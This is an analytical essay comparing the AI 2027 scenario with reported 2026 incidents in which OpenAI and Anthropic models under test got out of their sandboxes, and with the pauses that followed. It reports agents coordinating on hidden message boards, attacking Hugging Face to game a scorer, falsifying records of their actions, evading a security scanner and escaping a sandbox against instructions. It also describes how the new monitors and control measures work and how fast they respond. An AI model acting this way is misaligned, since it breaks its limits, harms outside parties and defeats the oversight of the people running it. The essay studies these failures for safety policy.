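Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and even less risky in 30. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for the military. Meanwhile, he wants AI technology to spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead, though he doesn't think publishing models openly justifies speeding up frontier AI. Slowing all deployment could hold back the technologies he is counting on.

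### Does risk grow gradually or jump?

The underlying disagreement is about how danger relates to adoption. In a proportional model, the chance of catastrophe each year is *kA*, where *A* is the share of important systems that AI runs and *k* is the yearly risk if AI runs all of them. If *k* is 10% (an invented figure), the yearly risk is 1% when AI runs a tenth of these systems and 5% when it runs half. Halving adoption halves the risk, and people can learn what to fix from smaller accidents along the way.

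In a threshold model, the risk stays low until one company's internal system reaches a certain capability, then jumps even if hardly anyone outside the company uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts in their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*.

Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the value of a lead in AI depends on how AI capabilities grow. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens. In the worst case, somebody makes a sudden leap and uses it to find all the other improvements first.

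Faster-than-exponential growth can turn a small lead into a large advantage. Suppose that a leader's capability is 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the number of months until its growth runs away. A rival two months behind has a capability of 1/(*τ* + 2), so the leader is ahead by a ratio of

(*τ* + 2)/*τ*.

The rival stays two months behind the leader throughout. A year before the runaway, the leader is only 1.17 times as capable as the rival. It is twice as capable with two months to go, and five times as capable with half a month to go. This is a toy model, but it shows how defenders who could keep up for years might suddenly fall far behind in capability.

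Applied to the committee's vote, the four views lead to different priorities:

| View | What matters most at the vote | Effect of slower release and adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Agent-4 needs strict limits, but it has little power yet, and people will have later chances to correct mistakes | More time to correct mistakes, but also slower benefits and weaker defences |
| Barak | OpenBrain has built too much on models that outsiders have never tested | Slower release leaves faults hidden for longer |
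| Buterin | Nobody else has an AI that can keep OpenBrain's in check | Harmful if it holds back defences |
| AI 2027's authors | Agent-4 may corrupt its successor | Little help once leaders trust Agent-5 |

Buterin is uneasy about the slowdown ending too, because even if the pause works, everyone's survival depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned.

The AIs in AI 2027 still need armies and factories to take over, as the proportional model suggests, but they also influence the people who decide how fast to adopt them, so the scenario doesn't quite fit either model of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat institutions as able to slow adoption however capable the AI becomes, whereas in the race ending the officials who could slow it take advice from Agent-5. The models therefore differ on whether institutions can keep making independent decisions as AI improves.

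### Use inside and outside the laboratories

A Census Bureau survey found that 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its software, in May. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that AI companies are four times further along than everyone else. A firm can count as using AI in the survey even if it uses AI for little of its work. Anthropic's figure is the company's own measure of one kind of work at one company.

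The share of people who use AI can be very different from the share of their work they use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Anthropic's 80% figure has a similar limitation. If its engineers had spent half their time writing code, and Claude now did 80% of that writing without taking up any of their time, they would work about 1.7 times as fast. In practice, people have to specify and check the code, so the gain would be smaller.

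The figures do support the narrower conclusion that an AI company can rely heavily on AI for an important part of its work while most firms report not using it at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory helps explain this. Software developers can test code quickly and undo many mistakes easily, so they have less reason than a hospital to delay adopting AI.

Low adoption across the economy is therefore poor evidence that AI companies are equally cautious. Training a successor looks like ordinary software work, so a company might adopt AI for it just as readily. But if the successor inherits hidden goals, as Agent-4 plans, the company may not find the mistake in time to undo it.

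## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies then had to decide what to pause and when to resume. The stakes were far lower than in AI 2027, but these were real decisions, made while the companies were competing with each other.

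### Break-ins by models under test

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Agents are models that work through a task on their own using software tools. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

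Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly took part, even though they recognised it was unethical and outside their task.

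The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the whole effort did nothing for their scores.

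Still, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

The incidents involving Anthropic's models also happened during tests. In the three it disclosed on 30 July, the company had deliberately removed the models' safeguards against hacking. The models could reach the internet because an outside testing firm's environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

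These cases are strong evidence that an AI can take serious unauthorised actions before its maker releases it. In the Hugging Face case, the released products were safer than the system under test. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

The companies took the safeguards off on purpose, so the incidents may show little about how the models normally behave. But companies have to run such tests to learn what a model could do in the worst case, and they usually run them before release. A policy that only delayed release would not reduce this testing, and might lead companies to do more of it.

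The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents gained access to computers, which the owners could repair and lock again. They gained no factories or weapons, and no officials who trusted their advice. They got in partly with login credentials that users had carelessly left exposed on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want society to become more resilient to attacks, could reasonably point out that better security at Hugging Face would have limited the damage whatever OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

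### The signs OpenAI saw first

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run. They worked out that the agents were using an internal software store to leave messages and reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

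On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the software store. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control over it. The staff took the store offline, removed the shared password the agents had used, blocked the known weaknesses, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

OpenAI did not notice until 19 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert about something apparently unrelated led OpenAI's investigators to the agents.

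Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. The failure to act seems more worrying, because better detection would do less to fix it. In early July, the staff who responded treated the problem as a hole in the software and closed it, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' cooperation mattered. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain also removes the visible problem without finding its cause.

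Events in late May and June fit fairly well with Max Harms's prediction that only alignment researchers would care about warning signs. OpenAI's response to the break-in does not fit, because the company blocked the test, shut down the research model, brought in outside investigators and delayed some of its most important training. But another company had suffered real damage by then. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee has to decide before Agent-4 has visibly harmed anyone.

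OpenAI has since changed who bears the burden of proof, the issue that divides the committee in AI 2027. The test on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI used a similar standard for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and it did so before it was sure of the danger. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI also told the American government about the delay, though a White House official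 described this to Axios as voluntary (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

However, this standard is easier to apply to hacking ability than to misalignment. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer, but they have no comparable test for whether a model like Agent-4 is secretly working against them. A company that slowed down whenever it could not rule this out might have to stay slow for a very long time.

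### What each company stopped

The earliest of these pauses affected the internal deployment of an OpenAI general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. The task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do that. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, the model evaded a security scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so.

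OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other competitors on the same task had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked idea was harmless, but pausing the model could not undo the leak.

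| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What preceded the restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, before July | Internal use of the long-running model | No length given; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July | New tests based on the failures, more alignment training, and monitoring of whole sessions |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Hacking tests | About two days | Repairs to the software store |
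| OpenAI, 20–25 July | ExploitGym, then all training and use of the research model behind the attack | Open-ended | OpenAI moved the model's weights into restricted storage |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause | Smaller training runs to check the models' behaviour, and new security requirements |
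| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Several weeks | Protections against misuse and unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | No end date given by 31 August | |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks for most; some still paused on 31 August | Manual review or better monitoring |
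| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | AI agents that tried to break out, and repairs to what they found |

Most of the pauses were partial. Reinforcement learning is only one stage of building a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic also briefly paused its in-house hacking tests, and that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

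This is roughly the narrow halt that people who stress alignment and oversight would recommend, but it can be hard to decide which systems are suspect. On 19 July, agents running a second unreleased OpenAI model, from the same family as Astra, used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to some of the company's systems. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved and that the two models had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If that's right, which outsiders can't easily check, stopping the whole family would have cost OpenAI a lot for little benefit.

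### What happened after work resumed

The July restart lasted about a day before agents got out again. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and in September a research model briefly used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident. The July intrusion had taken eleven days to discover, so the September response looks like progress, though the September incident may also have been easier to spot.

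OpenAI then paused again and used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company has barred internet access for frontier training.

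OpenAI had also attacked its own defences during the August pause, so it must have missed some of these weaknesses then or introduced them afterwards, since a research system changes constantly. A single pause that ends with the company declaring its systems safe therefore seems unrealistic. OpenAI also paused several times within a few months while working on systems much weaker than a superintelligence, which fits Kokotajlo's expectation of repeated stops.

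In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. She thinks pacing AI means companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that test, OpenAI either restarted too early in August or set its standard too low, but nobody outside the company knew the standard in enough detail to say so at the time. Axios doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic will always take long enough, because market pressure affects how long they can wait.

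### How the companies used the time

Fortune (2026) reports that both companies trace part of the problem to reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, because these can encourage reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI thinks the messaging began because it had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks, and they extended the habit to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

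Stronger sandboxes would make it harder for a model to act on what it has learned from this training, but they wouldn't change what it has learned. So it matters how the companies divided their effort among containing the models, monitoring them, and training them differently.

The work on monitoring is the easiest to assess. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident.

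The new system starts with simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI now requires the system for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company that adopts it can do noticeably less research.

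The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour should be quick enough against agents like those in July, which took a few hours to gather the first 50 participants on their message board and more than two days to break into Hugging Face. But each copy of Agent-4, running at fifty times human speed, could do about two days of thinking in that hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases, which would shorten the delay but leave the decision to software.

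OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. It now rewards them for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible, and grades how they complete a task as well as whether they do. New training environments teach them to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give orders. This addresses a failure in July, when one agent had doubts about attacking a real company but dropped them after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

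OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The pause can't explain all of the improvement, because it came from several long-running projects, some of them in the first stage of Astra's training. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, too.

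Even a very low rate of misbehaviour could matter when a company runs so many agents, because one agent was enough to start July's main message board. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would do this, an invented figure, and that a company launches 20,000 of them independently. The chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

A company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. Clean results from the usual number of tests are therefore reassuring about a single agent but much less so about a large group. Monitoring remains useful even when those results are good.

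Anthropic is more openly doubtful about its tests, saying that its audits before release gave no warning that its models were misaligned this badly. It has added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward bad behaviour. But it calls the whole area "unsettled science" and still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release. It expects better monitoring and less cheating in training to become harder to achieve as models advance.

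The company also reassigned many employees. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, some researchers who worked on early-stage training switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic said it paused some training environments so that it had time to strengthen its sandboxes and introduce real-time monitoring. But Gizmodo reports that the reassignments began in early April, well before Anthropic disclosed the July incidents. Reassigning staff didn't require a pause, and it didn't prevent the incidents, which happened partly because of an outside firm's mistake.

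OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but Axios lists several recent departures, including the company's head of safety systems and a former leader of AI safety teams. OpenAI let in a few outside researchers for short visits, while OpenBrain in AI 2027 recruits dozens. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not rechecked them.

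The pauses of 2026 seem to have improved containment and monitoring more clearly than alignment, so they are better evidence for the value of oversight than for the hope that a few weeks will produce an aligned model. Improving containment and monitoring first is probably right when agents are already breaking out, since a company can repair a sandbox in days but needs much longer to learn whether new training has worked.

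By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That count doesn't measure severity, and some cases may have been trivial. But OpenAI discovered many of them only when it reviewed its models' past activity, so in those cases nobody had stopped the agents at the time.

### Pausing alongside a rival

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain slows down while DeepCent keeps going. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents within weeks of each other, and their pauses probably overlapped. If two companies pause at the same time and for equally long, neither falls behind the other. That may have made these pauses easier to accept than OpenBrain's, though neither company had planned the overlap.

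Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait for each other to finish their pauses. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that some of its high-risk training environments were still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it planned to release Astra soon, and it released it that month. By then, OpenAI had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

According to Axios, Anthropic wants AI companies to coordinate their pace soon, through a legal arrangement that others can verify, much as Amodei's September essay proposed. The legal condition presumably refers to competition law, which makes agreements between rivals risky.

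The events also illustrate why verification is needed. Anthropic disclosed its pauses weeks after the incidents that caused them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to pause for exactly as long as OpenAI would have needed to know about the restart on the day it happened. If it had relied on the announcement, it could have kept waiting for another 22 days, twice the length of OpenAI's 11-day pause.

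### A weaker test than Agent-4

The agents in July were mainly trying to pass a test, whereas Agent-4 is secretly preparing a successor loyal to itself. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. But whenever the investigators saw agents write about their reasons, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, which is why OpenAI's monitors could detect so much afterwards.

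Some of the agents' behavior was closer to the story. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results but teach the rest something. OpenAI had not trained them to serve such a collective. If more capable models developed the same habits and also had reasons to hide them from people, they would resemble Agent-4 much more closely.

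The July group had little continuity between runs. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the attack on Hugging Face slowed. In AI 2027, by contrast, Agent-4's copies share a memory and keep working on the same project. An AI that can carry its plans from one run to the next would be harder to stop by ending a test.

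OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but then found another version still running, which they shut down on 29 July. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the research model resisted being switched off. OpenBrain would have to find and shut down every copy of an AI that runs its cybersecurity and has a reason to keep a copy running.

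Most of what outsiders know about these incidents and pauses comes from the companies. The METR and Redwood investigators had more access than most outsiders, including over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They looked mainly at one week in July and didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. For the later pauses, the public has to rely much more on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

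The September pause lasted 11 days and the August training pause two weeks, whereas OpenBrain's committee has to give up about three months on inconclusive evidence. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after one of its models had helped attack another company, but briefly enough that it could still release Astra in September. A company could pause briefly after another such attack and still refuse to give up months of progress over a suspicious safety test result.
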